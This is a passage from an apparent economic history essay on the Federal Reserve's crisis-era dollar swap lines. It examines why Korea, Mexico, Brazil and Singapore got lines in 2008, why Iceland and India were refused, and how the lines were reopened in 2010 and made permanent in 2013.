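Korea asked repeatedly for a swap line and was in visible trouble. Between 12 September and 22 October, the price of a dollar rose from 1,109 to 1,467 won. Korea had about $240 billion of reserves, but Citigroup estimated that $222 billion of its foreign debt was due within a year (cited in Lee 2008, *Korea Seeks Swap Fund With China, Japan*).

Chey, who worked for the Bank of Korea at the time, reports that the Fed turned Korea down until mid-October. The Fed objected that the won was not an international currency, that Korea lacked a top credit rating and that other emerging markets would then make requests too. The sequence below comes from Chey's account, except for the staff memo and the vote, which come from the FOMC transcript.

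| October 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Kang warns finance ministers and central bankers of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large rich and emerging economies, that trouble in emerging markets could spread back to rich ones |
| 18 | The United States, France and the European Commission announce an international summit on the crisis |
| 21 | President George W. Bush phones President Lee Myung-bak and asks for Korea's help with international cooperation |
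| 22 | Bush announces that the United States will host the G20 summit on 15 November |
| 24 | The Fed asks the Bank of Korea for a formal request, and a US official tells Korea's deputy finance minister that a line is likely |
| 24 | Fed staff send the FOMC a memo recommending the four lines |
| 28 | The FOMC approves them |

The Fed invited Korea's formal request on the same day that its staff recommended the line, so the important decision must have come earlier. Korea's credit rating and currency had not improved in the meantime. The Fed had dropped two of its objections, and it gave Brazil a line even though Brazil's rating was lower than Korea's. The third objection, that more countries would ask for lines, was still the committee's main worry on 28 October.

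Chey thinks the Fed changed its mind because of the G20 summit. The United States and Europe disagreed about how to reform the financial system, and Washington wanted allies among the emerging economies that would now take part in the talks. Brazil held the G20's presidency in 2008 and Korea would hold it in 2010. One Korean official said Bush's call in effect confirmed the swap line. When the Fed announced the lines, Paulson (2008), in *Statement by U.S. Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Federal Reserve*, linked them to the coming G20 meetings. He named the G20 members Brazil, Mexico and Korea but left out Singapore, which was not in the group.

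This is good evidence that the Treasury and the White House saw a diplomatic benefit in the lines, but weaker evidence that the Fed did. Bernanke told the FOMC that talks with the four countries had been going on for some time, first as a precaution, and that the danger had grown in recent weeks. A worsening crisis would have produced much the same timetable as a summit. Nobody mentioned the G20 in the FOMC's debate, and the Fed refused Indonesia, a G20 member, while accepting Singapore, which was not one. To account for these exceptions, Chey points to Singapore's seat on another international body, the Financial Stability Forum, and to a second motive, concern about the harm a country could do to the American economy.

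Kang's argument rested on that harm. The Asia Business Daily recounts a well-known anecdote in which his "reverse spillover" argument won Korea the deal. He warned that if emerging economies sold their Treasury securities to raise dollars, American interest rates could rise just as the government was preparing to borrow $700 billion for its own rescue program. The four countries owned about 9 percent of the Treasury securities held abroad. Between the end of August and the end of October, Korea's holdings fell from $42.1 billion to $36.2 billion and Brazil's from $152.6 billion to $141 billion. The Fed did not give in when Kang first made the argument, but Kohn's warning about forced sales of mortgage bonds was similar.

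Korea may also have had help from well-connected Americans. Lee reports that two senior figures at Citigroup, Robert Rubin and William Rhodes, "were said to have persuaded" reluctant Fed officials, but the newspaper gives no source for this. Rubin had been US Treasury secretary during Korea's 1997 crisis, and Geithner had worked under him. This would be a kind of personal tie, though through a commercial bank rather than between central bankers.

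### Who used the lines

South Korea was the only one of the four to use its line heavily. It owed the Fed just over $16 billion at the peak in early 2009, which would have required at least four drawings if none exceeded the subcommittee's $5 billion limit. Mexico drew once, taking $3.2 billion in April 2009 as a precaution. Brazil and Singapore drew nothing.

The Bank of Korea lent local banks $26.6 billion, partly from its reserves and partly from the Fed's line, according to Kyungsoo Kim in *Global Financial Crisis and the Korean Economy*. Baba and Shim (2011), in *Dislocations in the Won-Dollar Swap Markets during the Crisis of 2007-09*, found that the loans funded by the Fed calmed the private market for swapping won into dollars, while those funded from reserves did not. They argue that the Fed's dollars in effect added to Korea's reserves and so made lenders more confident. If the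 Bank of Korea had lent all $26.6 billion from its reserves of $240 billion, it would have had about $213 billion left, less than the $222 billion of foreign debt due within a year. Their finding supports the view that a country can frighten its lenders by spending its reserves, even when those reserves are large.

The announcement seems to have helped even before any of the four central banks drew on its swap line. Chey cites a study by the economists Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha, who found that the four countries' currencies rose by about 4 percent on average against the dollar within a day, while those of 23 other emerging markets slipped slightly. The cost of insuring government debt fell in both groups, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

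### Friendship or size?

The reasons that officials gave at the FOMC meeting were mostly economic.

| Country | Economic | Diplomatic | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | GDP of about $1 trillion; close ties to the US economy; company losses | National security; equal treatment with Canada | Praise for Ortiz; his assurance that he would use reserves first |
| Brazil | GDP of about $1 trillion; weight in Latin America; dollar shortage | Importance in the Western hemisphere | None |
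| South Korea | GDP of about $1 trillion; dollar shortage | Talks on a free trade agreement; too little attention to Korea abroad | None |
| Singapore | Financial centre; large surpluses | Importance in its region; unwillingness to go to the IMF | None, apart from the remark about Lee |

Officials may leave friendship out when they explain a decision to colleagues, especially when the meeting is being transcribed. The staff had chosen the four countries before the meeting, and Sheets, who was said to be close to Ortiz, presented the list. If a personal tie was decisive, it probably had its effect in the weeks before the vote, by getting Mexico's request an early and sympathetic hearing.

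The outcome still fits poorly with the idea that friendship decided it. Mexico had the best documented tie, but it got the same amount on the same terms as Brazil, which the committee trusted least. Korea got the same line too, although *Bankers' Trust* describes no friendship between its central bankers and the Fed. If the Fed had wanted to do Ortiz a favour, it could have dropped the extra safeguards from Mexico's line, as Canada's line was also $30 billion and had none of them. Even without Ortiz, Mexico had the strongest claim. It was a neighbour with a large economy and had been a swap partner for decades, so the Fed would probably have put it on any list of emerging markets.

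All ten voting members supported the lines, although Plosser and Stern did so reluctantly. Geithner, Kroszner and Kevin Warsh were willing to let the Foreign Currency Subcommittee open lines with emerging markets by itself, as it could with rich countries. Fisher, Plosser, Stern and Sandra Pianalto of the Cleveland Fed wanted the full committee to decide on any further country. Bernanke agreed with them, which limited how much friendships could help other countries get lines later. Kohn later recalled being uncomfortable that the Fed had become an "arbiter of the soundness of other countries' policies".

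Size does not fully explain the list either. Singapore's economy was less than a fifth the size of any of the other three. India, with a GDP of more than $1 trillion, did not get a line, though it was the next country Sheets would have considered.

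## Iceland and India, whose requests were refused

*Bankers' Trust* lists seven central banks that asked the Fed for a swap line and did not get one: those of Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. Detailed records exist only for Iceland and India. The book argues that both countries had less chance because their governors were outside the circle of trusted central bankers. Both men were outsiders, but Iceland's banks were so large and so weak that the Fed had good reason to refuse any governor, and India's governor had been in office for less than two months.

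### Banks too big for their country

Iceland's three main banks, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, grew very fast between 2004 and 2007, largely by borrowing abroad. Nathan Sheets told the FOMC in October 2008 that the banking system had liabilities of about $170 billion. Iceland had asked for $1–2 billion, which he put at 5 to 10 percent of its GDP. That implies a GDP of about $20 billion, so the banks owed more than eight times what the country produced in a year. Iceland's central bank could not create the foreign currencies the banks owed, and in spring 2008 it had only €1.9 billion in reserves.

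Davíð Oddsson, the governor of Iceland's central bank, was not an economist. He had been prime minister for thirteen years and then foreign minister before his appointment in 2005. The most detailed account of his search for dollars is *The 2008 Icelandic Bank Collapse* (2018), a Centre for Political and Economic Research report that Iceland's finance ministry commissioned. Its main author, Hannes Gissurarson, sat on the central bank's supervisory board until 2009 and is sympathetic to Iceland. The report is still useful because it quotes Oddsson's letters and takes much of its chronology from a parliamentary investigation that was far more critical of him.

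### Spring 2008: Geithner, Trichet and King

Jean-Claude Trichet told Oddsson that the ECB would help only if Iceland entered an IMF program. Oddsson recalled that Timothy Geithner called this offer "the Kiss of Death", because asking the IMF for help would suggest that the banks were failing and could start a run on them. Mervyn King thought an IMF assessment would be enough. In the assessment it delivered on 14 April, the IMF found the banks' position difficult but manageable and supported seeking swap lines, as long as each bank also planned how to shrink.

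Geithner met an Icelandic delegation in New York the same day. He had already discussed the request with the heads of the Bank of England, the ECB, the Swedish central bank and the BIS, and all of them were sceptical. The personal ties among central bankers were therefore working against Iceland before the meeting began. Geithner told the delegation that a swap line would have to be at least $10 billion, because markets would take anything smaller as a sign of weakness.

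A $10 billion swap line would have equaled about half of Iceland's GDP. If Iceland had drawn all of it and defaulted after the krona lost half its value, the Fed would have held krona worth only $5 billion, leaving a shortfall equal to a quarter of Iceland's annual output. Any line large enough to calm markets was more than Iceland could safely repay.

King refused on 23 April for similar reasons. He wrote to Oddsson that Iceland's banks had outgrown the central bank's ability to rescue them and that the only solution was to shrink them quickly. He added that a small swap might draw attention to the problem and look like "a political gesture rather than a credible financial strategy". Oddsson answered the same day that swap lines would make a crisis much less likely and that trouble in Iceland could spread to other countries, but he got no reply.

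### The "love letters"

Two days after King's refusal, Trichet phoned Oddsson, angry that Icelandic banks were giving the ECB one another's bonds as collateral. Oddsson himself called these bonds "love letters". The banks had subsidiaries in Luxembourg, which could borrow euros there. If Glitnir issued a €100 million bond to Landsbanki, and Landsbanki issued one of the same size to Glitnir, the two banks together would be no richer, but each would have a bond it could pledge to the ECB for cash. If one bank then failed, the other would be likely to fail too, leaving the ECB with the bonds of two failed banks.

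The banks' borrowing from the ECB had risen from €1 billion to almost €4 billion, and they had pledged about €2 billion of each other's bonds. They had not broken any ECB rules, and banks in other countries were also finding inventive ways to borrow from it. But Yves Mersch, governor of Luxembourg's central bank, complained that the Icelanders respected "the letter, but not the spirit" of the rules.

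Less than a week after Trichet's call, Landsbanki announced that it would offer its Icesave savings accounts in several euro-area countries. Dutch savers deposited more than €1.5 billion within about four months. Nout Wellink, governor of the Dutch central bank, warned Oddsson that Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not repay these savers if Landsbanki failed. Trichet and Wellink therefore had reasons to distrust Iceland's banks, whatever they thought of Oddsson personally.

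King and Stefan Ingves, governor of Sweden's central bank, had agreed to raise Iceland's problems at a dinner of the Group of Ten governors in Basel on 4 May. There is no public record of what anyone said, but the Centre for Political and Economic Research believes that opinion there hardened against helping Iceland. Ingves could draw on a new, more balanced report by his staff. His analysts found Iceland's banks profitable and their assets good, and thought that swap lines might raise confidence, but they doubted that even doubling Iceland's reserves would be enough in a liquidity crisis.

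### The Nordic line

Oddsson got one agreement that spring. At a meeting in Oslo on 14 May, he asked the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish governors for €500 million each. Ingves was reluctant and the Danish governor tended to agree with him, while the Norwegian was more willing. During the talks, Oddsson phoned Iceland's prime minister, Geir Haarde, and handed the phone to Ingves. Haarde promised to press the banks to shrink, keep public spending under control and reform the state housing fund. The central banks announced the swap lines two days later, and the cost of insuring the Icelandic banks' debt fell at once.

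The lenders had to trust Iceland to reform because the help came first. Iceland argued that its banks could not sell assets or borrow on reasonable terms until confidence returned, and that a swap line would restore it. Once the line was in place, though, Iceland would be under less pressure to reform. Ingves, who had worked at the IMF, described the arrangement as "an IMF program without the IMF". He later said that the Icelanders had signed everything and then delivered nothing.

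At the BIS annual meeting in June, Ingves refused to greet Eiríkur Guðnason, one of Iceland's other two central bank governors and an old acquaintance. When they met in an elevator, he offered Guðnason his left hand. Ingves later admitted that he had been rude, but said he was angry about the broken promises and meant nothing personal. Their acquaintance did not protect Iceland's standing once Ingves believed that its authorities had broken their word.

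The Icelandic side replied that some reforms needed more time and that nobody could sell bank assets on a large scale in that market. The banks did act on one demand. By the end of July they had repaid the loans they had secured with each other's bonds, and by early September they had cut their total debt to the ECB from €4.6 billion to €3.3 billion. But they used some of their new deposits to do it, which increased the risk to foreign savers.

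When Iceland asked to draw on the Swedish line, Ingves at first refused. According to *Bankers' Trust*, he released the money only after Iceland reached an agreement with the IMF in October, because the IMF would then monitor whether Iceland kept its promises.

### The Fed's answer

Oddsson asked Geithner again in June, this time arguing that the size of a line mattered less than "the perception of strong allies", but Geithner refused.

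On 24 September the Fed announced swap lines for Denmark, Norway and Sweden. That day, Oddsson wrote to Geithner that markets saw the Nordic countries as a group and might conclude that the Fed had abandoned Iceland. In Oddsson's account, they spoke the next day, and Geithner said the Scandinavians needed dollars and Iceland did not. A day later Geithner called back to say that the Fed could not justify a line and that its help would be too small to make a difference. Oddsson asked again on 2 October. The following afternoon, William Dudley told him that Iceland's banking sector was too big, but that the New York Fed might take part in an IMF program, especially if the ECB did.

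Geithner took Oddsson's calls and returned one within a day. Oddsson was also on warm terms with President George W. Bush, and had used this in 2003 to delay the withdrawal of American fighter jets from Iceland. But these ties could not change the size of Iceland's banks, and *Bankers' Trust* cites a former Icelandic official who said that Geithner, King and the Nordic governors had lost trust in Oddsson.

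All three banks collapsed between 6 and 8 October. On 24 October Oddsson wrote to Geithner again, pointing out that the banking system had shrunk and that Iceland now had an agreement with the IMF. This seemed to answer both of the Fed's earlier objections, but the Fed still refused. The US ambassador in Reykjavik, Carol van Voorst, had urged Washington to help, partly because of Iceland's strategic position.

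This last refusal is the hardest to explain by the size of the banks. Distrust of Oddsson could have played a part, but there are simpler explanations. The main banks that might have needed the dollars had already failed, so a swap line would have helped finance a government's recovery program, which was the IMF's job. Dudley had also promised nothing, and the ECB, which he had hoped would take part, was not among the lenders who joined the IMF.

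### Was the distrust fair?

Iceland's parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission in December 2008. Its members, a Supreme Court judge, the parliamentary ombudsman and an economist at Yale, reported on 12 April 2010 (Special Investigation Commission, 2010). The commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010) attributes the failure mainly to how the banks had operated.

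JURIST's *Iceland parliament committee implicates former PM, bank chief in banking crisis* (2010) reports that the inquiry also found seven officials grossly negligent, including Haarde and Oddsson, who knew about the banks' foreign debts but did nothing to reduce the danger. According to The Independent, the judge who led the inquiry said that the two men had kept information from the relevant ministers in spring 2008. VoxEU's *Iceland's special investigation* quotes the inquiry's account of Ingves's view that unclear ownership and rapid growth had put the banks in a dangerous position, and that the government did not seem to understand this or know what to do.

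The losses also support the sceptics. Ordinary creditors eventually recovered about 30 percent of what Glitnir and Kaupthing owed them, but only 14 percent of what Landsbanki owed them, because its depositors had to be paid first. These figures do not prove that the banks were insolvent in April, since a collapse itself destroys value, and two of their British subsidiaries turned out to be solvent. Still, it is hard to believe that banks with losses this large had needed only a little cash to survive.

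Gissurarson's best objection is that the Fed helped countries whose banks had also been reckless. The Swiss National Bank planned to use its line to help pay for up to $60 billion of assets from UBS, a bank whose assets were almost five times Swiss GDP. Denmark drew on its line nineteen times while its government was supporting Danske Bank and others. The Fed evidently did not require a country's commercial banks to be healthy. But it lent to central banks, and Switzerland and Denmark could support their banks and still repay the dollars. Iceland could not have covered losses on the scale of its banks' debts.

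Fed officials also seem not to have taken Iceland very seriously. At an FOMC meeting in March 2006, Donald Kohn asked about a report on weaknesses in Iceland's banks. Ben Bernanke jokingly requested a full report on Iceland, and the room laughed. *Bankers' Trust* points out that New Zealand got a line despite its small size and weak banking ties to the United States. The book gives the amount as $25 billion, but the Federal Reserve's transcript says $15 billion. However, the staff expected New Zealand's line to meet its banks' need for dollars, whereas they thought $1–2 billion would do little against a loss of confidence in Iceland's banks, which owed $170 billion.

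Personal distrust therefore influenced the Fed's answer less than the book suggests. A better-liked governor might have persuaded Europeans to join a larger rescue in April, tied to a plan to shrink the banks. But the governors who doubted that Iceland would carry out such a plan were mostly right.

### India, just outside the line

India is a better test of the book's argument because its banking system was not close to collapse. At the October FOMC meeting, Sheets said that wherever the Fed drew the line, some country would be just outside it and would seem much like those inside. He thought India had the next best case, but considered its financial system less developed and less connected to the rest of the world than those of the four chosen countries.

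| What the staff looked for | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| A large economy | GDP of about $1 trillion | GDP of more than $1 trillion |
| Links to global finance | Stronger than India's, according to Sheets | Less integrated, according to Sheets; but US banks had more at stake there than in several countries with lines |
| Sound policies | Low inflation and no large deficits, according to Sheets; high inflation, according to *Bankers’ Trust* | Not discussed at the meeting |
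| A need that a line could meet | Dollar shortage getting worse | One of the fifteen economies with the largest dollar shortages |

The case for choosing Brazil over India was weak, and Sheets admitted that these were hard judgments and that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. The British official Paul Tucker recalled being astonished that India was excluded, because it was going to be a power. But the Fed also wanted to keep the list short because it feared further requests. When Richard Fisher asked whether other countries had approached the Fed, Sheets said they had, and that the staff had done all they could to discourage them. The published transcript does not show whether India had asked by then, because the Fed blacked out these countries' names.

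Duvvuri Subbarao became governor of the Reserve Bank of India in September 2008. He began his account of his time there by telling Sahasrabuddhe that he was not a career central banker. He had been India's finance secretary, and another central banker thought this background kept him out of the inner circle because governors like to see themselves as above politics. A former governor from a third country said Subbarao and Bernanke lacked the familiarity that makes an open conversation easy, though there was no hostility between them.

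A political or administrative career can't have been much of a barrier by itself, since Trichet had also been a civil servant and Brazil's Henrique Meirelles came from commercial banking. Subbarao's more obvious handicap was that he had been in office for less than two months when Fed staff recommended the four lines on 24 October. He could hardly have attended more than one of the Basel meetings by then. Bernanke said that the Fed had been talking to the four successful countries for some time. If India started those talks late, it would have had weak ties and a poor chance of getting a line, but the weak ties need not have caused the refusal.

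Subbarao stayed in office until 2013 without getting a swap line from the Fed. This is also inconclusive, because the Fed opened no new line for any other emerging market in those years.

### Outside the dinners

Subbarao said that the BIS held a formal meeting for emerging economies, while the rich countries' governors also had private dinners. A few governors, usually from the Group of Seven rich countries, often agreed on the main points before a larger meeting, and everyone else then heard the result as a settled decision.

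Exclusion of this kind can hurt a country even if nobody in the meetings dislikes its governor. He cannot correct a mistake or offer a compromise before the others decide, and he may not learn their reasons. Iceland is the clearest example. King and Ingves discussed its banks with the Group of Ten governors in May, but in July Oddsson could tell his government only that he had a "feeling" that European central banks had reached a consensus against rescuing them. One central banker also saw quiet frustration in Subbarao's memoir that nobody had clearly explained why India did not get a line.

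Even so, neither case shows that attending the dinner would have changed the outcome. The guests in May already had King's calculations and Trichet's complaints about collateral, and Oddsson had made his case to several of them by letter or phone.

### Dollars from Japan

India did obtain a dollar swap from the Bank of Japan. *Bankers' Trust* credits this to the trust between Subbarao and Masaaki Shirakawa, who liked Subbarao and called him extremely intelligent. Subbarao said he dealt with Shirakawa far more often and closely than he had with any Japanese official when he was finance secretary. The book also cites the terms as evidence of trust, since Japan lent dollars it could not create and would receive rupees, which were not freely convertible.

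However, the book gives only the year of the agreement, 2008. If the two sides signed it before September, Subbarao was not yet governor, and his friendship with Shirakawa as a fellow central banker cannot explain it. Shirakawa had good relations with Subbarao's predecessor, Y. V. Reddy, so a personal tie might still have helped. But Japan also had dollar swaps with Indonesia and South Korea, which suggests a wider policy of supporting Asian economies.

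### The other five

The record is much thinner for the other countries on the list.

| Country | What is recorded |
|---|---|
| Chile | Had one of the fifteen largest dollar shortages. Fisher called it the only other country he might include. Sheets spoke of what to do "if Chile comes to us", so its request may have come later. |
| Dominican Republic | Had a less severe dollar shortage; no account of the talks. |
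| Indonesia | Officials approached Geithner and Bernanke at IMF and G20 meetings. They recalled Geithner brusquely telling them to get their house in order first. |
| Peru | Had a less severe dollar shortage; no account of the talks. |
| Turkey | Had one of the fifteen largest dollar shortages; no account of the talks. |

The Indonesian policymaker who described Geithner's reply was not very surprised by the refusal, because Indonesia was smaller than the emerging economies the Fed was considering, but the manner of it stood out. Sahasrabuddhe's 2022 paper also counts Hungary and Russia among the refusals, although her later book leaves them out. Hungary could also turn to the ECB, which agreed to lend it up to €5 billion against securities. Fed staff thought the ECB should deal with European emerging markets in general.

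### What refusal cost

Iceland suffered the most visible harm from being refused. When the Fed left it out of the announcement of Nordic swap lines, investors could see that its neighbours had support it lacked. Two days later, Iceland's central bank announced that its talks with the Fed had ended without an agreement. Foreign banks cut credit lines and depositors withdrew money. On 7 October, with the collapse under way, the central bank announced a €4 billion loan from Russia, but it had to soften the statement within hours, and the loan never came.

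The Centre for Political and Economic Research argues that a $10 billion line could have scared off the hedge funds betting against Iceland, perhaps without the central bank drawing on it. Given the effect of the much smaller Nordic lines in May, this is plausible for a few weeks or months, but the line would not have repaired bad loans. Even the Centre blames the final collapse mainly on the British government, which closed two Icelandic-owned banks in London in October.

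The four chosen countries' currencies jumped after the Fed's October announcement, while those of other emerging markets did not. This difference is the closest thing to a measure of what countries without a line missed, which was a quick gain in confidence. However, Aizenman and Pasricha's study does not separate countries the Fed had turned down from those that never asked. India could draw on its reserves and its swap with Japan, and it did not have to borrow from the IMF.

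## The lines reopened in 2010 and made permanent in 2013

All fourteen of the Fed's crisis swap lines expired on 1 February 2010. The Federal Reserve (2010) saw no strain in the markets when it closed them along with most of its other emergency programs. Three months later, European banks were again struggling to borrow dollars, because of a debt crisis in Greece. Jean-Claude Trichet telephoned Ben Bernanke on Saturday 8 May, and by Sunday night the Fed had announced new lines. The evidence that a leader's call started the decision is more direct here than for any other decision on the swap lines.

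### A weekend in May

By spring 2010, investors doubted that Greece could repay its government debt. They did not know whether stronger euro-area governments would help or how much European banks stood to lose. By May, longer-term dollar loans had become very expensive or unavailable in Europe, according to Yale New Bagehot's case study on the 2010 lines.

Trichet phoned Bernanke, told him in confidence about what Bernanke called "very significant decisions" the ECB's executive board had just made, and asked him to reopen the lines. Mervyn King and Masaaki Shirakawa called on Sunday morning with the same request, and the FOMC met by videoconference that day. *Bankers’ Trust* quotes the transcript, in which Bernanke told the committee that Trichet had made "what I would characterize as a personal appeal" and that he "feels it is very important for us to support him".

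Bernanke had summoned the committee before King and Shirakawa called on Sunday. Luecke (2010), in *Arrangements for a Videoconference on May 9, 2010*, told members on Saturday to join at 11:15 the next morning. Their calls therefore did not cause the meeting, though they may have affected who got a line. Trichet's call probably prompted it, although the memo doesn't show what time on Saturday it was sent. Luecke was also making arrangements for participants at the BIS in Basel, so some Fed officials may have been talking to European central bankers in person that weekend.

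The Fed announced lines for the ECB, the Bank of England, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of Canada at 9:15 on Sunday evening. It added the Bank of Japan at noon on Monday, and the ECB drew its first dollars on Tuesday.

The Fed moved much faster than in 2007, partly because it could reuse the old contracts. According to the reporter Steven Beckner, Fed spokeswoman Michelle Smith said the terms and mechanics closely matched those of the expired lines. The ECB was also less hesitant now that Europe's troubles were public, and Trichet asked outright for the lines.

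### What else the committee weighed

According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, members agreed that the lines could limit the strain in dollar markets and the harm to the American economy. American banks had $24 billion of exposure in Greece and Portugal and another $208 billion in Spain, Ireland and Italy, according to the Irish Times' *Cantillon*, which draws on the 2010 transcripts.

Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said days later that the Fed had not acted "out of any special love for Europe". Beckner also quotes him as saying that European problems were starting to endanger American markets. Kocherlakota was defending the decision to the American public, so he had good reason to leave friendship out. But Fed officials had been giving each other the same explanation in private since 2007.

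The committee also returned to William Poole's old question of why the ECB could not use its own dollars. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks had just over $150 billion in reserves. Bernanke replied that both the ECB and the Fed wanted to keep those reserves separate, in case the ECB needed them to intervene in currency markets. He also thought the lines would raise confidence and symbolize cooperation. The reserves would have been enough, since the ECB never owed more than $89.7 billion on the new line, but nobody could have known this in May 2010. Seventeen months earlier, the ECB had owed more than $310 billion.

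For the same reason, William Dudley, by then president of the New York Fed, defended unlimited lines. Banks that fear a fixed sum will run out have a reason to borrow early, whereas an unlimited line can reassure them even if they hardly use it.

The committee also had to consider critics at home. At a congressional hearing, Representative Alan Grayson had asked Bernanke which foreign banks received the Fed's money, and Bernanke answered, "I don't know." His answer may well have been true, because the foreign central banks chose the borrowers, but it did not help the Fed's reputation. Smith warned the FOMC in 2010 that anything it was "keeping secret" would fuel speculation in Congress. The House wanted the Fed to get the Treasury's approval before a foreign currency swap. Chris Dodd, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, rejected that proposal in June, according to ForexLive's *House-Senate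 Regulatory Reform Panel Supports Ongoing GAO Audits*.

The members therefore agreed to publish the contracts and, every week, the amount each central bank had drawn. During the panic of 2008, the journalist Neil Irwin reports, only two people at each regional Reserve Bank could see information about the Fed's lending. The weekly figures also let anyone follow the ECB's need for dollars, which ECB officials had been anxious to hide in 2007.

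Members wanted the Fed to consult the US government, and they insisted that the Fed reopen the lines only if European authorities took strong action on public finances and financial markets. All the voting members then approved the lines. The resolution authorized Bernanke to agree to them "as discussed by the Committee today" without spelling out these conditions, so he had to judge whether the Europeans had done enough.

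European authorities announced a €500 billion program to help euro-area governments, and the ECB said it would buy government and private debt. Trichet's trust in Bernanke helped, because it meant Bernanke knew something of the ECB's plans before the markets did. But the committee's help depended on what Europe did in return, so it was not simply a favour to Trichet.

### How much the calls explain

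The evidence for May 2010 is better than for the earlier lines because Bernanke told his colleagues about the calls within about a day, at a transcribed meeting, rather than in an interview years later. The transcript shows that the leaders asked each other directly for help and that Trichet shared confidential plans with Bernanke. The committee voted about a day after Trichet's call.

But by "personal appeal" Bernanke may have meant that Trichet phoned him directly instead of sending a request through his staff, and a new ECB president who was not his friend could have done the same. Bernanke may also have used the phrase to stress to the committee how important the matter was to the ECB.

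Sahasrabuddhe argues that the Fed could not have reopened the lines without Bernanke's connections to the other leaders. This seems too strong. Switzerland and Canada got lines on the same day as the ECB, although Yale New Bagehot names only the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan as having asked for lines directly.

Her argument is strongest for Japan. Shirakawa told her that the Fed saw no need for a Japanese line at the time because the European crisis had not affected Japan. He also said that his close relationship with Bernanke made it much easier to raise the subject. King gave a similar account of his own request, and the Bank of England did not use its new line before 2013. The need for dollars therefore explains the British and Japanese lines less well than the ECB's.

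But the Fed could have had other reasons to include them. Donald Kohn had argued in 2007 that joint action draws less attention to any one country's banks, and Britain and Japan had been among the largest users of the old lines. Canada also received a line, which it did not use, and there is no record that its governor appealed for one.

### Sheets's proposal of November 2009

The Fed would not have needed to reopen its swap lines that weekend if the FOMC had accepted a proposal Nathan Sheets made six months earlier. By November 2009 banks were borrowing less from the Fed's emergency programs, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes, and the temporary lines were due to expire. Sheets suggested standing lines with the ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the Swiss National Bank. He also suggested enlarging the small standing lines with Canada and Mexico, because leaving them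 unchanged might strain the Fed's relations with both countries.

Sheets worried about staff turnover. In ten years, he said, "the folks in New York who did all the work" might have moved to other jobs, and their successors would have to work everything out from scratch, as he and his colleagues had done. He thought that a Fed with four working lines could easily expand to fourteen in a crisis, but that going "from zero to four" would be much harder.

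He exaggerated a little, given the 2001 contract, but after ten years without any lines there might be few people left who had ever arranged one. He was worried about losing practical knowledge, which a contract and regular use can preserve, not friendships between governors. The weekend in May 2010 came too soon to test his warning, because he and Kohn were both still there.

James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed asked what would happen to the partners whose lines the Fed discontinued. Sheets thought they could reasonably expect new lines if a crisis came within a year or two. After eight or ten years, he said, "there is a lot of water under the bridge", and the Fed might choose differently.

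Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed and Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed wanted to include more partners than Sheets's six. Rosengren pointed out that a standing line would show that the Fed was "comfortable having them as a counterparty", so a country left out might suffer by comparison. Yellen worried about the reaction if the Fed told Korea it no longer belonged in the same category as before.

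The committee also struggled to find a rule that would justify a short list. Size was hard to use as a criterion because the list included Switzerland, a small country. Bullard imagined officials in Asia objecting, "This is an old club that you guys have been fostering for years." He saw that others might accuse his colleagues of choosing their friends, though he was not doing so himself.

The FOMC put off the decision, and all the temporary lines expired less than three months later.

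### Five standing lines

The FOMC authorized the May 2010 lines until January 2011 and then extended them several times. In November 2011 the six central banks agreed that each could borrow any of the others' currencies, although at the time they needed only dollars. They also cut the interest rate on dollar drawings from one percentage point above the overnight index swap rate to half a point above it. According to Beckner, FOMC members hoped that a lower rate would reduce the stigma of borrowing. Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed voted against the changes, and some other members doubted that they would be enough.

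Total borrowing rose from about $2 billion in October 2011 to nearly $100 billion in December, and peaked at $109.1 billion in February 2012. The lower rate probably contributed to the increase, but private dollar loans had become more expensive at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The lines would have expired in February 2014 without another renewal, Investment Executive reported. In October 2013 the FOMC voted unanimously to make all five permanent. The Federal Reserve (2013) announced that they would remain "until further notice", and they were still in place when the pandemic began in 2020.

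The committee's discussion was short. Sahasrabuddhe concludes from the transcripts that the push for permanent lines came largely from the Fed and not from a partner's request. Trichet, King and Shirakawa, who had phoned Bernanke in 2010, had all left office by then and were no longer in a position to ask.

### Mexico's omission

Sheets had left the Fed by October 2013, and this time Mexico was not on the list. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed was concerned that the Fed had not warned the Mexicans. He said they were "highly sensitive" about being treated any differently from Canada and asked his colleagues to tell them as early as possible. Other officials replied that the Fed did not usually give other central banks advance notice.

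*Bankers' Trust* connects Mexico's omission with Sheets's departure, since he had helped design the emerging-market lines and had proposed including Mexico in 2009. But the Fed had already left Mexico out in May 2010, when Sheets was still in his post. At a meeting that month, officials decided to explain the exclusion only if someone asked about it. In 2013 the FOMC was making its five existing lines permanent, and including Mexico would have meant opening a new one.

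Guillermo Ortiz had left the Bank of Mexico at the end of 2009, and the loss of that tie could have contributed to the Fed's decision not to reopen Mexico's line in May 2010. But the Fed also left out eight other former partners that month, including Australia and Sweden, which suggests that the decision had more to do with keeping the list short than with Mexico in particular.

### What a standing line settles in advance

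Most of the terms come from the contracts of 2010 and the changes of 2011.

| | Already agreed | Still to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No overall limit; Canada's limit of $30 billion ended in 2014 | The size of each drawing |
| Exchange rate | The market rate on the day, used again for repayment | Nothing |
| Interest | Half a percentage point above the overnight index swap rate | Whether to change the rate, as in 2011 |
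| Length | Up to 88 days, unless the two central banks agree otherwise | The length of each drawing |
| Missed repayment | The New York Fed can turn the unpaid sum into a new swap on the same terms | How to recover the money if the borrower still cannot pay |
| Purpose | Lending to commercial banks, not intervention in currency markets | Whether the market needs the dollars |

According to the Federal Reserve's announcement, a central bank can draw dollars on a standing line only after the two central banks involved "judge that market conditions warrant such action".

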